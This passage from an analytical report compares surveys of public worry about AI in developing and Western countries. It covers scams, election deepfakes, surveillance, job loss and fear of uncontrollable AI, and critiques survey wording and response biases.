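Fraud losses are hard to use as a check on people's fears. A bank may record that a customer sent money to a criminal without knowing whether the voice on the phone was cloned, so a rise in total losses would not show that AI had caused it. Many victims never report the crime, and they may be least likely to do so where they expect no help. Low recorded losses in a poor country would therefore not show that fraud is rare there.

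Election deepfakes are easier to count because some of them are public. *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, lists 133 deepfakes in 30 countries and reports that 39% of elections held since autumn 2023 had a significant deepfake campaign. Audio appeared in 69% of the cases. This matters where people exchange voice messages, because a short recording has fewer visible signs of forgery than a video.

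The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, built a larger database from media reports. IPIE (2025) says it covers every reported political use of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. Because the database depends on media reports, a low count can mean either that a country has few deepfakes or that few reporters are looking for them. A fake speech that spread through village chat groups in Bangladesh may be missing, while one about an American candidate would probably have attracted several journalists.

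The effects so far seem smaller than many people feared. *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, from CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, concludes that the expected "deepfake election" did not happen in 2024 or 2025. People used generative AI mostly for entertainment, satire and saving effort. Of the recorded uses that involved national parties and candidates, 38% were beneficial, for example by making campaign material accessible to more voters.

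CIVICUS found that in some developing countries "cheapfakes", which are misleading media made without AI, were still more common than deepfakes. Examples include a slowed-down speech or an old photograph with a false caption. Voters in these countries who say they fear AI-made lies may have mostly seen lies made without AI. Their concern about deception would be well founded even if the survey question was wrong to focus on AI.

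The worry may still be justified. CIVICUS argues that fake content, with or without AI, continues to weaken trust in elections and journalism, and people can reasonably fear what has not happened yet. There are no comparable figures for 2025, partly because news coverage of election deepfakes declined, according to CIVICUS. But the number of recorded cases cannot explain why 64% of people worry about manipulated elections. No one has compared worry in each country with a reliable count of the deepfakes its voters saw.

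### Weapons, infrastructure and state surveillance

Most survey questions on misuse concern harms to individuals or elections, and there is much less evidence on how people view larger attacks. The poll by The Elders comes closest to measuring fear of attacks on infrastructure. In it, 80% feared cyberattacks, but respondents could have had in mind anything from a stolen email password to a blackout across Java. The Google survey's item on "harmful and illegal activities" is even broader, since it could cover a fake invoice, a hacked dam or a home-made virus.

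The published results of the Melbourne, Google, Elders and Project Liberty surveys include no separate figure on AI-aided biological weapons or terrorism in any developing country, so they cannot show whether Indians or Kenyans would rank these dangers above scams.

The Google survey provides some evidence on military AI, but it measures enthusiasm rather than worry. Ipsos asked half of each sample how excited they were about AI in national defence. The share who were very or extremely excited was 58% in Nigeria, 50% in India, 38% in Brazil and 36% in South Africa, compared with 23% in Britain and 12% in the United States. Defence was among the least popular uses of AI in most of these countries. People can also want AI to protect their country and fear an enemy that has it, so these answers do not show that they are unworried about AI weapons.

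Government surveillance has received more attention. In the Project Liberty survey, a median of 63% expected AI to lead governments to use more facial recognition for public safety and law enforcement. The median excludes China, where J.L. Partners, which ran the survey, did not ask the question. Theodule reports 79% in Brazil and 77% in South Africa, compared with 58% in the United States, 57% in Britain and 55% in France. More South Africans expected greater use of facial recognition than expected more scams or more false information.

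Expecting the government to use more facial recognition is different from fearing it. In São Paulo, a shopkeeper who has been robbed may welcome cameras that recognise thieves, while a protest organiser may dread them, but both would say that the government will use more of them. How people read the question probably depends on how much they trust the state. In the Google survey, 58% of Indians had a lot of confidence or total confidence in their government to oversee AI in the public interest, compared with 37% of people in Nigeria, 29% in Brazil, 28% in South Africa and 7% in the United States.

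American opinion is only roughly comparable. In the survey Laughlin describes, 30% of Americans agreed that AI companies' products had been or would be used for mass surveillance, nine points fewer than chose misinformation. That question was about companies' products and did not mention the government.

Questions about privacy do not measure concern about surveillance either. Hampson and colleagues report that nearly everyone they surveyed in India, Kenya and South Africa was worried about how others handle their data. But the question was about the internet in general, and respondents may have been thinking of an advertiser, a thief or a government ministry. The Melbourne survey's item on human rights is closer to the subject, and 79% of people across the 47 countries said they were worried, but the item does not mention surveillance.

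### Differences in level and in order

People in developing countries worry more, less or about as much about misuse as Western samples, depending on the question. In the Project Liberty survey, they were more likely to expect AI to increase crime and false information. In the Melbourne survey, they were about equally concerned about harms in general, and in the Google survey they were less concerned about scams and deepfakes. The Google survey is the best of the three for comparing levels of concern, because it measured how strongly people felt and published results for each country. But its respondents in poorer countries were unusually connected to the internet and unusually fond of AI, so it cannot show that whole populations there are less worried.

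The same survey also shows how concerned people in each country were about misuse relative to their overall level of concern. The table gives each country's average for all eight concerns, and how far its average for the two misuse items (illegal activities; scams, deepfakes and false information) was above or below that.

| Country | Average of all eight concerns | Misuse compared with that average |
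|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 6.9 | +0.5 |
| United States | 7.7 | +0.4 |
| Mexico | 7.0 | +0.4 |
| Brazil | 6.9 | +0.3 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | +0.1 |
| Nigeria | 6.7 | +0.1 |
| South Africa | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| India | 6.7 | 0.0 |

Misuse stands out from other concerns in the United States and in all three Latin American countries. In Britain it stands out barely more than in Nigeria, South Africa or India. Western countries therefore don't share a single ranking of risks from which developing countries differ. It is unknown whether misuse stands out in Kenya or Indonesia.

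## Job loss

People in developing countries are much more likely than people in the West to expect AI to take their own job. In 2024 they were also more likely to expect it to destroy many jobs in their country, but by 2025 that difference had almost disappeared.

### Many jobs lost in the country

In autumn 2025, 67% of the people Ipsos surveyed in 30 countries thought AI would probably lead to many job losses in their country, three points more than a year earlier. The share was highest in Indonesia and Singapore (76%) and lowest in Japan. Ipsos's summary gives 46% for Japan, but its country chart gives 48%, which fits the reported six-point rise from 42%.

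The expectation rose most in Great Britain, Poland and Singapore, by nine points each, and by eight in the United States and France. It fell by nine points in Indonesia, seven in Brazil and five in Argentina. The simple average for the 11 developing countries in the survey fell from 69% to 68%, while the average for the 12 Western ones rose from 62% to 67%. The gap shrank from seven points to one, mainly because Westerners became more pessimistic. The ranges within the two groups are also almost the same, from 61% to 76% in developing countries and from 59% to 73% in Western ones.

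Yes-saying is unlikely to have caused the change in the West, because national answering habits do not shift that much in a year. The fall in Indonesia is harder to interpret because the share of Indonesians who expect AI to create many jobs also fell, by six points. Indonesians may have called fewer things likely in general, or Ipsos may have reached somewhat different people. In Brazil, the share expecting new jobs rose four points while the share expecting losses fell, which looks more like growing confidence.

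In the 2024 poll by The Elders, 81% of respondents were worried about job losses from automation. The average for the poll's four developing countries must have been at least 76%, even if every American respondent was worried. That is higher than Ipsos's late 2024 figures for all of these countries except Indonesia, perhaps because people can worry about job losses without thinking the losses will be large or even likely.

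Neither poll shows whether people expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports a closer question, on which 64% of Americans said they expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5% said they expect more.

### Losing one's own job

For the GPO-AI survey in late 2023, researchers at the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto asked more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries whether a computer or machine would replace their job within ten years. *Will AI Replace Jobs?*, Voronoi's chart of the results, shows that 54% of all respondents answered "definitely" or "probably" yes. The table lists their answers alongside Ipsos's 2025 survey figures on job losses in the country. All figures are percentages, and a dash means Ipsos did not survey the country.

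| Country | Own job: definitely replaced (2023) | Own job: definitely or probably replaced (2023) | Many jobs lost in the country: likely (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 16 | 76 | 76 |
| India | 36 | 75 | 62 |
| Pakistan | 31 | 72 | – |
| China | 13 | 70 | – |
| Kenya | 20 | 66 | – |
| Mexico | 21 | 65 | 66 |
| South Africa | 23 | 61 | 72 |
| Brazil | 14 | 57 | 61 |
| United States | 18 | 48 | 69 |
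| France | 7 | 48 | 73 |
| Japan | 5 | 43 | 48 |
| Australia | 10 | 39 | 72 |
| United Kingdom | 8 | 38 | 69 |
| Germany | 10 | 34 | 59 |

The "definitely" answers alone, which news reports often quote, are a poor basis for comparing countries because people in some countries avoid the ends of a scale. They put Americans ahead of Indonesians, Brazilians and Chinese, and only two points behind Kenyans. Adding the "probably" answers moves Indonesia from below the United States to first place. The combined figure is safer. By that measure, between 55% and 76% in the nine developing countries, including Argentina, expected to lose their job to a machine, compared with 34% to 49% in the nine Western countries.

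The GPO-AI respondents, however, were unusually familiar with AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reports that 82% of Indian respondents and 81% of Kenyan respondents had heard of ChatGPT. More than a year later, about half of the Kenyans whom Pew interviewed at home had heard nothing about AI. The 66% figure for Kenya therefore describes well-connected Kenyans, who are more likely than farmers to do work that software can take over. The question also referred to "a computer or machine" rather than AI, so a Mexican car worker could have been thinking of a welding robot.

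More recent surveys put the countries in a similar order. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that about two thirds of internet users in India and South Korea think AI might replace their job, compared with about half in China and the United States. In this survey, China is no longer close to India, and South Korea, a rich country, is level with India.

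Gallup International, an association of polling companies unrelated to the American company Gallup, asked more than 60,000 people in 61 countries whether they were worried that AI could replace their job. *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that 36% were worried and 46% were not. The percentage who were worried minus the percentage who were not was +61 in the Philippines, +36 in Indonesia, +9 in Malaysia and +2 in Thailand, compared with −21 in Australia and −23 in Japan. People in emerging economies were generally more worried than people in advanced ones, but the gap between the Philippines and Thailand (59 points) was much larger than the gap between Thailand and Australia (23 points).

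The time period also matters. When Ipsos asked in 2023 about the next five years rather than ten, only 36% of respondents worldwide expected AI to replace their current job, and 57% expected it to change how they do that job. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the same 36% for replacement and 60% for change.

The most striking disagreement is about India. The Free Press Journal's *Indians Second In World To Feel 'AI Will Positively Impact Jobs'* reports that only 17% of Indian employees surveyed by the payroll company ADP thought AI would replace their jobs, compared with 75% of Indians in GPO-AI. ADP surveyed only people who had jobs, and at least some of its questions were about the coming year. Its 17% may also count only people who felt this strongly, as its figure for optimistic employees does. If so, the fairer comparison is with the 36% of Indians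 who answered "definitely" in GPO-AI. Even so, anyone who quotes a single figure for Indians' fear of losing their jobs should say which question it answers.

### Why the two fears differ

People can expect AI to destroy many jobs without expecting to lose their own. Ipsos (2026) found that 58% of people in New Zealand thought AI would make the job market worse within three to five years, but only 23% of workers thought it was likely to replace their own job. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* reports on a poll of more than 4,500 adults in the United States, Britain, India and Brazil. In Britain, 70% were concerned about AI's effect on the economy and 39% about its effect on their own job. Many people in the other three countries also considered their own jobs safe.

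This gap exists partly because a country can lose many jobs while most people keep theirs. If AI eliminated one job in ten, it would be a national crisis, but nine in ten workers would have been right to think their jobs were safe. People may also know which parts of their own work a computer cannot do, but assume other people's jobs are simpler than they are.

In India the gap seems to run the other way, with more people expecting to lose their own job (75%) than expecting many jobs to disappear in the country (62%). The comparison is loose, because the figures come from different surveys two years apart, and Ipsos asked about job losses alongside predictions for the coming year. But Indians were also no more hopeful about their own job than about the job market. In Ipsos's 2023 survey, 48% thought AI would improve their own job and 49% thought it would improve the job market. Respondents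 were more hopeful about their own job in South Africa (51% against 38%), Indonesia (62% against 50%) and Great Britain (32% against 21%). Affluent, connected Indians may expect AI to affect their own jobs as much as most others, or even more.

### Sixteen Latin American countries

The longest series of surveys on fear of job loss in developing countries comes from Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey that normally interviews people face to face. In *Will AI Take My Job?*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed answers from 48,403 people in the 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2023 surveys. The 16 countries covered include Brazil, Mexico, Bolivia and Honduras, and a few richer ones such as Chile and Uruguay.

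Respondents could strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. Across all four years, 63% agreed, but the statement changed each time. The table gives the approximate share who agreed each year, calculated from the published results.

| Year | What respondents judged | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI and robots will eliminate more jobs than they create | About 76 |
| 2018 | Robots will take my job or a family member's | 84 |
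| 2020 | Robots will take away my workplace within 10 years | About 45 |
| 2023 | Robots will take my job within 10 years | About 48 |

Cremaschi and colleagues describe a peak of fear in 2018, but acknowledge that the mention of family members probably inflated it. Respondents with working relatives had more jobs to worry about. No respondent strongly disagreed in 2018, compared with more than 12% in 2020 and 2023. That is hard to believe of thousands of people in 16 countries unless the answer options or the coding differed. Only the last two years are close enough in wording to show a trend, and they suggest a small rise.

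The 2023 result also helps check the answers to a similar question in GPO-AI that year. About 48% of Latinobarómetro's respondents expected a robot to take their job within ten years, compared with 57% in Brazil, 64% in Chile and 65% in Mexico in GPO-AI. The difference may arise because GPO-AI's wording, "computer or machine", covers more than robots, or because its samples were better connected to the internet. Cremaschi and colleagues dropped respondents who left any relevant question unanswered, so their sample probably under-represents people with little education too.

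Fear of job loss was high in Venezuela and Paraguay in 2017 and 2018 and had fallen noticeably by 2020. In most other countries, it dipped in 2020 and rose part of the way back by 2023. Brazil had unusually large shares of respondents at both ends of the scale every year, which the researchers interpret as a deep division over automation. It could equally reflect the tendency to choose extreme answers that Smith and colleagues found in Brazil.

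To find out who was most afraid, the researchers used ordinal logistic regression, a method for answers that have an order but no exact size. For each step k on the scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), the model is:

log(chance of an answer at or below k ÷ chance of an answer above k) = threshold for k − sum of (coefficient × characteristic)

The researchers fitted a model for each country and year, adding characteristics one at a time as long as each improved predictions for people whose data weren't used to fit the model. A positive coefficient means that a characteristic is associated with answers closer to "strongly agree", which indicate more fear. Education and political orientation were the most consistent predictors. People in the political centre differed slightly from those on the left and right, and gender hardly mattered after 2017.

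Cremaschi and colleagues conclude that less educated people are more afraid, but their coefficients may show the opposite. In 2023 the coefficient was −0.21 for people with little education and +0.08 for highly educated people, which according to the formula means that the less educated were less afraid. The researchers interpret negative coefficients as more fear when they discuss education, but as less fear when they discuss age, where they conclude that younger people worry more. These interpretations cannot both be right, because the coefficients come from the same model. The study is therefore not good evidence that less educated people in Latin America are more afraid, though the claim may be true elsewhere, since Gallup International did find more worry among people with less education.

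The effect of education was small, whatever its direction. In 2023, a person's country was almost ten times as informative as their education for predicting their answer, but even country removed only about 2% of the uncertainty.

The study then sorted respondents into four groups by their views on politics and the economy. In 2020, 48% of the "disillusioned pessimists", who distrusted institutions and expected the economy to worsen, feared for their jobs, compared with 42% of the "optimistic institutionalists". By 2023 the gap had narrowed to three points. Fear of robots in Latin America is therefore spread widely across society and is not mainly due to general pessimism.

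### What "your job" means in India or Kenya

More than four in five workers in India and Kenya have informal work, without a proper contract or social insurance. A tomato seller at a market in Kisumu, for example, has no employer who could replace her with a computer, so she might reasonably tell a surveyor that her job is safe. But if nearby office workers lose their jobs to AI, she will lose customers, and some of those workers may set up stalls next to hers, so her income could fall by half.

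Translation makes this worse. In Hindi, *naukri* usually means a salaried job, while *kaam* means any work. A street vendor in Lucknow may say she has no *naukri* to lose, but she would have an opinion about whether AI threatens her *kaam*.

Many respondents have no paid work. Of the about 21,000 people in the United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development*, just over two in five were in the workforce. If a pollster asks everyone about "your job", students and homemakers have to guess at a future job, imagine a relative's or skip the question.

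Pakistan is either one of the least worried countries or one of the more worried ones, depending on who is counted. In the Gallup International survey, only 13% of Pakistanis were worried about AI replacing their job, according to The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions*. But 52% had no paid work, almost 26% gave no answer, and only 10% had a job and were not worried. Among the Pakistanis who expressed an opinion, about 57% were worried, which is much closer to the 72% in GPO-AI.

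When a bank in Manchester replaces its outsourced telephone staff with AI, the people who lose their jobs may work in Bengaluru or Nairobi, even if they do their jobs well and their own employer uses no AI. These workers may be more aware of this risk than the survey question's wording suggests. Their salaries may also support parents and siblings. For such households, Latinobarómetro's question about a family member's job measures the danger better than a question about the respondent's own.

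These industries are too small to explain national figures by themselves. India's technology and outsourcing companies employ five to six million people, about 1% of the country's workers. In the Philippines, where worry was highest in South-East Asia, the share is roughly 4%. Outsourcing could still influence opinion more widely if many young people hope for outsourcing jobs or if the news covers every round of layoffs. Outsourcing workers are probably also over-represented in online panels.

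### Are the most worried countries the most exposed?

Economists estimate exposure to AI by listing the tasks in each occupation and judging how many AI could do or help with. They then count the people in each country who work in exposed occupations. In January 2024 the IMF published estimates for three groups of countries. It also estimated how many exposed workers AI was less likely to help, and so more likely to replace.

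| Country group | Jobs highly exposed to AI (%) | Exposed and less likely to benefit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60 | 33 |
| Emerging market economies | 40 | 24 |
| Low-income countries | 26 | 18 |

The International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, used a different method in 2025 and considered only generative AI. It estimated that 34% of jobs in high-income countries were exposed to the technology to some degree, compared with 11% in low-income countries. Poorer countries have more farmers, builders and market traders, whose work is mostly physical, and fewer clerks and accountants.

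By these estimates, the most worried countries are not the most exposed. The four countries in the next table rank in opposite orders on worry and exposure.

| Country | Expect a machine to replace their own job, GPO-AI (%) | Jobs highly exposed to AI, IMF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 75 | 26 |
| Brazil | 57 | 41 |
| United States | 48 | 60 |
| United Kingdom | 38 | About 70 |

Indians may have good reason to worry about their jobs despite the IMF's figure. It covers the whole workforce, more than two fifths of which is in farming, while the survey mostly reached Indians who had heard of ChatGPT. A programmer in Pune may be as exposed to AI as one in London. The survey question also covered computers and machines in general. In 2016 the World Bank estimated that about two thirds of jobs in developing countries could in principle be automated, a larger share than in rich countries, because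 so much of the work was routine. The AI estimates do not apply to the answers of respondents who were thinking of harvesters and factory robots.

Exposure also does not measure how badly losing a job would hurt. A dismissed clerk in Hamburg can claim unemployment benefit, while one in Lahore may have to rely on relatives. The clerk in Lahore can reasonably worry more even if she is less likely to be dismissed.

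Worry about the country's jobs fits the estimates of exposure to AI somewhat better. This worry has recently risen in Great Britain, France and the United States, which have many exposed office jobs, and GZERO Media reports that concern about white-collar and entry-level work is especially acute in advanced economies. But Germans were among the least likely to expect heavy job losses, although their economy is also highly exposed, and Indonesians were among the most likely.

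## Fear of losing control of AI

Some writers on AI governance treat fear of uncontrollable AI as a Western concern. Frimpong (2024), in *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension*, says people in Western countries worry mainly about job losses, privacy and "existential risks posed by superintelligent AI", while Africans worry more about dependence on Western technology, foreign control of their data and the loss of low-skilled jobs. Frimpong writes that Latin Americans worry mainly about privacy and government surveillance, and that people in much of Asia see AI chiefly as a source of economic growth.

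The review is weak evidence for this contrast. It draws on about 150 English-language studies from 2018 to 2023 and adds no survey of its own. Frimpong sorted the worries under headings such as privacy, job displacement, state surveillance and economic impact. No heading covered loss of control, so a study of Kenyans who feared it would have had no obvious place. For the Western fear, the review cites only Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who argues that superintelligent AI could escape human control. One academic's argument is little evidence of what the Western public fears.

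General polls make the claim seem more plausible. Lippert reports that concerns about AI were especially widespread in high-income countries in 2026, and Diego-Rosell describes high levels of worry in the West. But people can worry about AI because of jobs or false information without thinking about losing control of it. The claim is also ambiguous. It could mean that Westerners consider loss of control more likely than other people do, or that they rank it higher among AI's dangers, and one could be true without the other.

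### A rogue program that nobody can shut down

The widest comparison of how likely people think a loss of control is comes from a late 2024 Ipsos survey, which asked about a rogue AI program "that can't be shut down". On average, 43% of people in the 13 developing countries thought such a program would probably cause havoc in 2025, compared with 31% in the 13 Western ones. Ten developing countries exceeded the highest Western figure, which was 35% in France, Belgium and Italy. More people called the event likely than unlikely in only six countries, all developing: Malaysia, Indonesia, India, the Philippines, Turkey and Thailand.

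Not every developing country fits this pattern. Argentina, at 25%, was level with Sweden and below the other 12 Western countries. China and Colombia, both at 32%, were close to the Western average.

Figures in parts of Asia were already high before ChatGPT. When Ipsos asked about the year 2023, the average across all countries was 27%, but the figures for India, Indonesia and China were much higher, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023). The average was also 27% a year earlier. It rose to 35% in late 2023, after ChatGPT made AI familiar to millions of people, and was the same in late 2024. Ipsos did not repeat the question in late 2025, when its only predictions about AI concerned jobs, so the 2024 figures are the latest.

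Figures for single countries can jump for reasons unrelated to AI. In China, the share of respondents who expected a rogue AI fell by 16 percentage points between late 2023 and late 2024. Over the same period, the share who expected an asteroid to hit the Earth fell by 19 points, and the share who expected a new pandemic fell by 12. Ipsos probably reached different people, or respondents had become less willing to call any event likely.

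Respondents may not have pictured AI acting against human wishes at all. Ipsos was surprised that the average had not risen after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed millions of computers around the world. The outage did not involve AI acting against human wishes, but a traveller stranded in Johannesburg might well have remembered it when she read about a program causing havoc. Others may have thought of a computer virus. Staff at a hospital in Accra that rents its software from an American company might take a program that nobody on the spot can switch off to mean simply dependence on foreigners, which is the worry Frimpong attributes to Africans.

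The wording causes two more problems. Ipsos's report gives two versions of the question, one about havoc "globally" and one about havoc in the respondent's own country, and people could reasonably answer them differently. The question also covered only one year, so anyone who expected people to lose control of AI in 2035 should have answered "unlikely".

### Rogue AI, asteroids and aliens

Ipsos also asked about an asteroid and aliens in the same survey, and those questions can serve as control items here too. The table shows the percentage for rogue AI minus the percentage for each control item. Ipsos published the percentages but not the differences.

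| Country | Rogue AI likely (%) | Asteroid likely (%) | Rogue AI minus asteroid | Aliens likely (%) | Rogue AI minus aliens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 64 | 45 | 19 | 27 | 37 |
| Indonesia | 54 | 48 | 6 | 25 | 29 |
| India | 53 | 51 | 2 | 53 | 0 |
| South Africa | 40 | 25 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| Brazil | 39 | 21 | 18 | 22 | 17 |
| United States | 34 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| Great Britain | 27 | 10 | 17 | 7 | 20 |

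Subtracting the asteroid figure makes most of these countries look alike. Malaysia, Brazil, Great Britain, South Africa and the United States all fall between 15 and 19 points, so chance could explain their order. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 people each in Malaysia, Indonesia and South Africa for its 2026 AI Monitor. If it did the same for this survey, the difference for each of those three countries could be off by about six points.

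In the wider group, the developing countries' 12-point lead also disappears. With the asteroid as the control item, the average difference is 13 points in the 13 developing countries and 15 in the 13 Western ones. With aliens, it is 18 and 19. The West's lead is too small to mean much, and Western countries differ a good deal among themselves, from 10 points in Canada to 20 in France with the asteroid.

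The difference score is only a rough measure of how many people single out AI, because the published percentages do not show how far the two groups of respondents overlap. Of every 100 Indians surveyed, 53 called a rogue AI likely and 51 called an asteroid strike likely. The share who called only the rogue AI likely could be as low as 2%, if all 51 are among the 53, or as high as 49%, if the groups overlap as little as possible and only four people called both likely. In Great Britain, where few people expected an asteroid strike, the range is narrower, from 17% to 27%. India's true figure could therefore be far below or far above Britain's, and finding out would require the individual answers.

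As with job losses, Indonesia's result depends on the control item. The difference is 6 points when the control item is the asteroid but 29 points when it is aliens, so it is unclear how Indonesia compares with the West.

The formula that assumes a fixed share of the population says yes regardless, and that everyone else answers sincerely, gives a similar result to plain subtraction. With the asteroid as the control item, the estimates are 35% for Malaysia, 23% for Brazil, 20% for South Africa, 19% each for the United States and Great Britain, 12% for Indonesia and 4% for India. Malaysia's lead is larger than with plain subtraction, but India and Indonesia still rank lowest.

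India's score is low whichever control item is used, and there is another reason to distrust its high original figure. Ipsos made six predictions about world security, and between 51% and 55% of Indians called each of them likely. These included the use of nuclear weapons (55%) and a new pandemic (54%), but also the end of the war in Ukraine (51%) and of the conflicts in the Middle East (55%). In Great Britain the six figures ranged from 10% to 35%. People who weighed each event separately would probably not rate war, peace, disease, asteroids and rogue AI as equally likely. The Indian figure may therefore mostly reflect yes-saying, though some of these respondents may also be afraid of AI.

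By contrast, yes-saying alone is unlikely to explain the results in Malaysia or Turkey. Between 42% and 68% of Malaysians called each of the six predictions likely, so they distinguished between events, and rogue AI scored well above both control items, the asteroid and aliens. The evidence is nearly as strong for Turkey, where 49% called rogue AI likely, 19 points more than for the asteroid and 24 more than for aliens.

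The evidence on likelihood does not support the claim that the fear is Western. The original figures suggest the opposite, and the corrected ones show no clear difference between the two groups of countries. However, the figures are two years old, and Western opinion may have changed since. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), in Politico, reports that the share of Americans who expect AI to make society worse rose from 34% in 2024 to 40% in 2026. Their fear of a rogue AI may also have grown.

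Answers to questions about smaller transfers of control follow a similar pattern. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of 29 countries in which 57% of adults were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car and about half with being operated on by a robot. Filipinos were the most uneasy about both, while Japanese and South Koreans were more comfortable than most. Americans were more uneasy than average about driverless cars but close to the average on robot surgery.

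Differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes that Bautista and colleagues measured, so nationality is a weak predictor of a person's view. Filipinos also expressed unease in this study when asked about discomfort rather than likelihood, which suggests that the 51% who expected a rogue AI were not all just agreeing with the question. Still, someone who has driven in Manila may distrust a driverless car because of the traffic, without any wider fear of machines escaping control.

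### AI as a threat to the world

The Elders asked a broader question in their 2024 poll of the United States and four developing countries. Overall, 60% of respondents saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 76% for climate change and 71% for pandemics. Some 29% had limited or no knowledge of AI's risks.

The Elders publish no separate figures on AI for the four developing countries, but the five-country total sets a lower limit for their average. Even if every American had called AI a significant threat, the average for the other four countries would have been about 50%. The true average may well be higher. The summary gives an American figure for only one threat, climate change. It worried 62% of Americans, which implies an average of about 80% in the other four countries. If Americans were also less alarmed than the others about AI, more than 60% of people in the four developing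 countries saw it as a threat.

The 60% who called AI a significant threat could include people who fear for their jobs as well as people who fear losing control of AI. Most respondents in the same survey worried about automation and cyberattacks, and either would be reason enough to call AI a threat.

Support for a pause in AI development can likewise reflect concerns other than losing control of AI. The Elders cite other research in which 79% of Chinese respondents and 68% of French ones thought development should pause. Support was higher in the developing country, but the French respondents objected to AI's effects on work and its use in surveillance, and the Chinese respondents may have had similar reasons.

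### Extinction and superintelligence

Polls about the worst outcomes of AI come almost entirely from the West. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,770 American adults that YouGov conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. In that survey, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

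YouGov's 63% for Americans is almost the same as Ipsos's 64% for Malaysians, but Ipsos asked about a single year and YouGov set no time limit. When Ipsos asked Americans about 2025 alone, only 34% expected a rogue AI. The different time frames, the different descriptions of the event and a year of news about AI could all have contributed to the 29-point gap between the two American figures. Malaysians' figure might be higher than 64% if they answered YouGov's question, but nobody appears to have asked them.

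More polls followed in September 2026, after two safety warnings from inside the AI industry made headlines. One came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. The other came from a senior safety researcher who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, a Russian-language report from Azerbaijan, covers a Politico survey of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. Between 55% and 65% of people in each country rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as moderate or higher, and between 22% and 33% saw little or no risk. On average, 12% considered it almost inevitable. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reported foreign opinion.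 There appears to be no poll of Azerbaijanis or Pakistanis on this question.

*AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database compiled by Ready Research, shows how narrow the coverage is. It contained 1,785 questions from 50 countries as of August 2025. The table compares some of its groups of questions.

| Subject | Questions | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| General risks and benefits of AI | 124 | 37 |
| Losing one's own job to AI | 35 | 24 |
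| Extinction or catastrophe | 13 | 10 |
| Superintelligence and loss of control | 12 | 10 |
| Support for a ban on superintelligence | 5 | 1 |
| Likelihood of human-level AI or superintelligence | 3 | 1 |

Ready Research does not name the ten countries in its overview, so some may be developing ones. Otherwise, there appear to be no published national figures on extinction or superintelligence for India, Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Malaysia, Kenya, Nigeria or Pakistan. The survey by Hampson and colleagues measured only trust in superintelligence and gave no national figures.

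There appears to be no national figure on fear of losing control of AI for Kenya, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Ghana or any low-income country. Kenya and Nigeria are the largest gaps among the countries that pollsters usually visit. Any claim about how much "Africans" fear uncontrollable AI currently depends on data from better connected people in South Africa, one of the continent's richer countries.

This leaves the claim about Western fear of extinction untested. Most people in several Western countries see a real risk, but there are no comparable polls elsewhere to show whether that is unusual. Comparing the Western results of September 2026 with older figures from developing countries would be misleading, because the Western polls were taken just after the warnings.

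### Where loss of control ranks among harms

A fear can be widespread and still rank below others. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

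Two of the largest international lists of AI harms leave out loss of control, so they can't be used to rank this fear. The closest of the 13 outcomes in the Melbourne survey is system failure, and none of the eight concerns in the Google survey is about AI escaping human control.

Ipsos's 2024 predictions allow a rough comparison of how likely people thought different events were. The table gives the percentage who expected each event in 2025. Only the first and fifth events concern AI directly.

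| Country | AI costs many jobs | Personal data leaks online | Nuclear weapons used | New pandemic | Rogue AI causes havoc | Asteroid hits Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 73 | 68 | 67 | 68 | 64 | 45 |
| Indonesia | 85 | 71 | 79 | 65 | 54 | 48 |
| India | 59 | 56 | 55 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| South Africa | 68 | 51 | 65 | 53 | 40 | 25 |
| Brazil | 68 | 46 | 57 | 45 | 39 | 21 |
| United States | 61 | 58 | 37 | 39 | 34 | 19 |
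| Great Britain | 60 | 49 | 35 | 35 | 27 | 10 |

Rogue AI ranks fifth of the six in all seven countries and in the other 26 that Ipsos surveyed, including Argentina, China, Turkey and the Philippines. If loss of control were a distinctively Western fear, it should rank higher in Western countries than elsewhere, but on this list it ranks the same.

Respondents' tendency to say yes cannot easily explain a ranking that holds in 33 countries, but the ranking has other limits. Some gaps are tiny, such as the single point between a pandemic and a rogue AI in India, and Ipsos chose very different kinds of events. More importantly, respondents judged how likely the events were, not how severe they would be or how much they worried about them.

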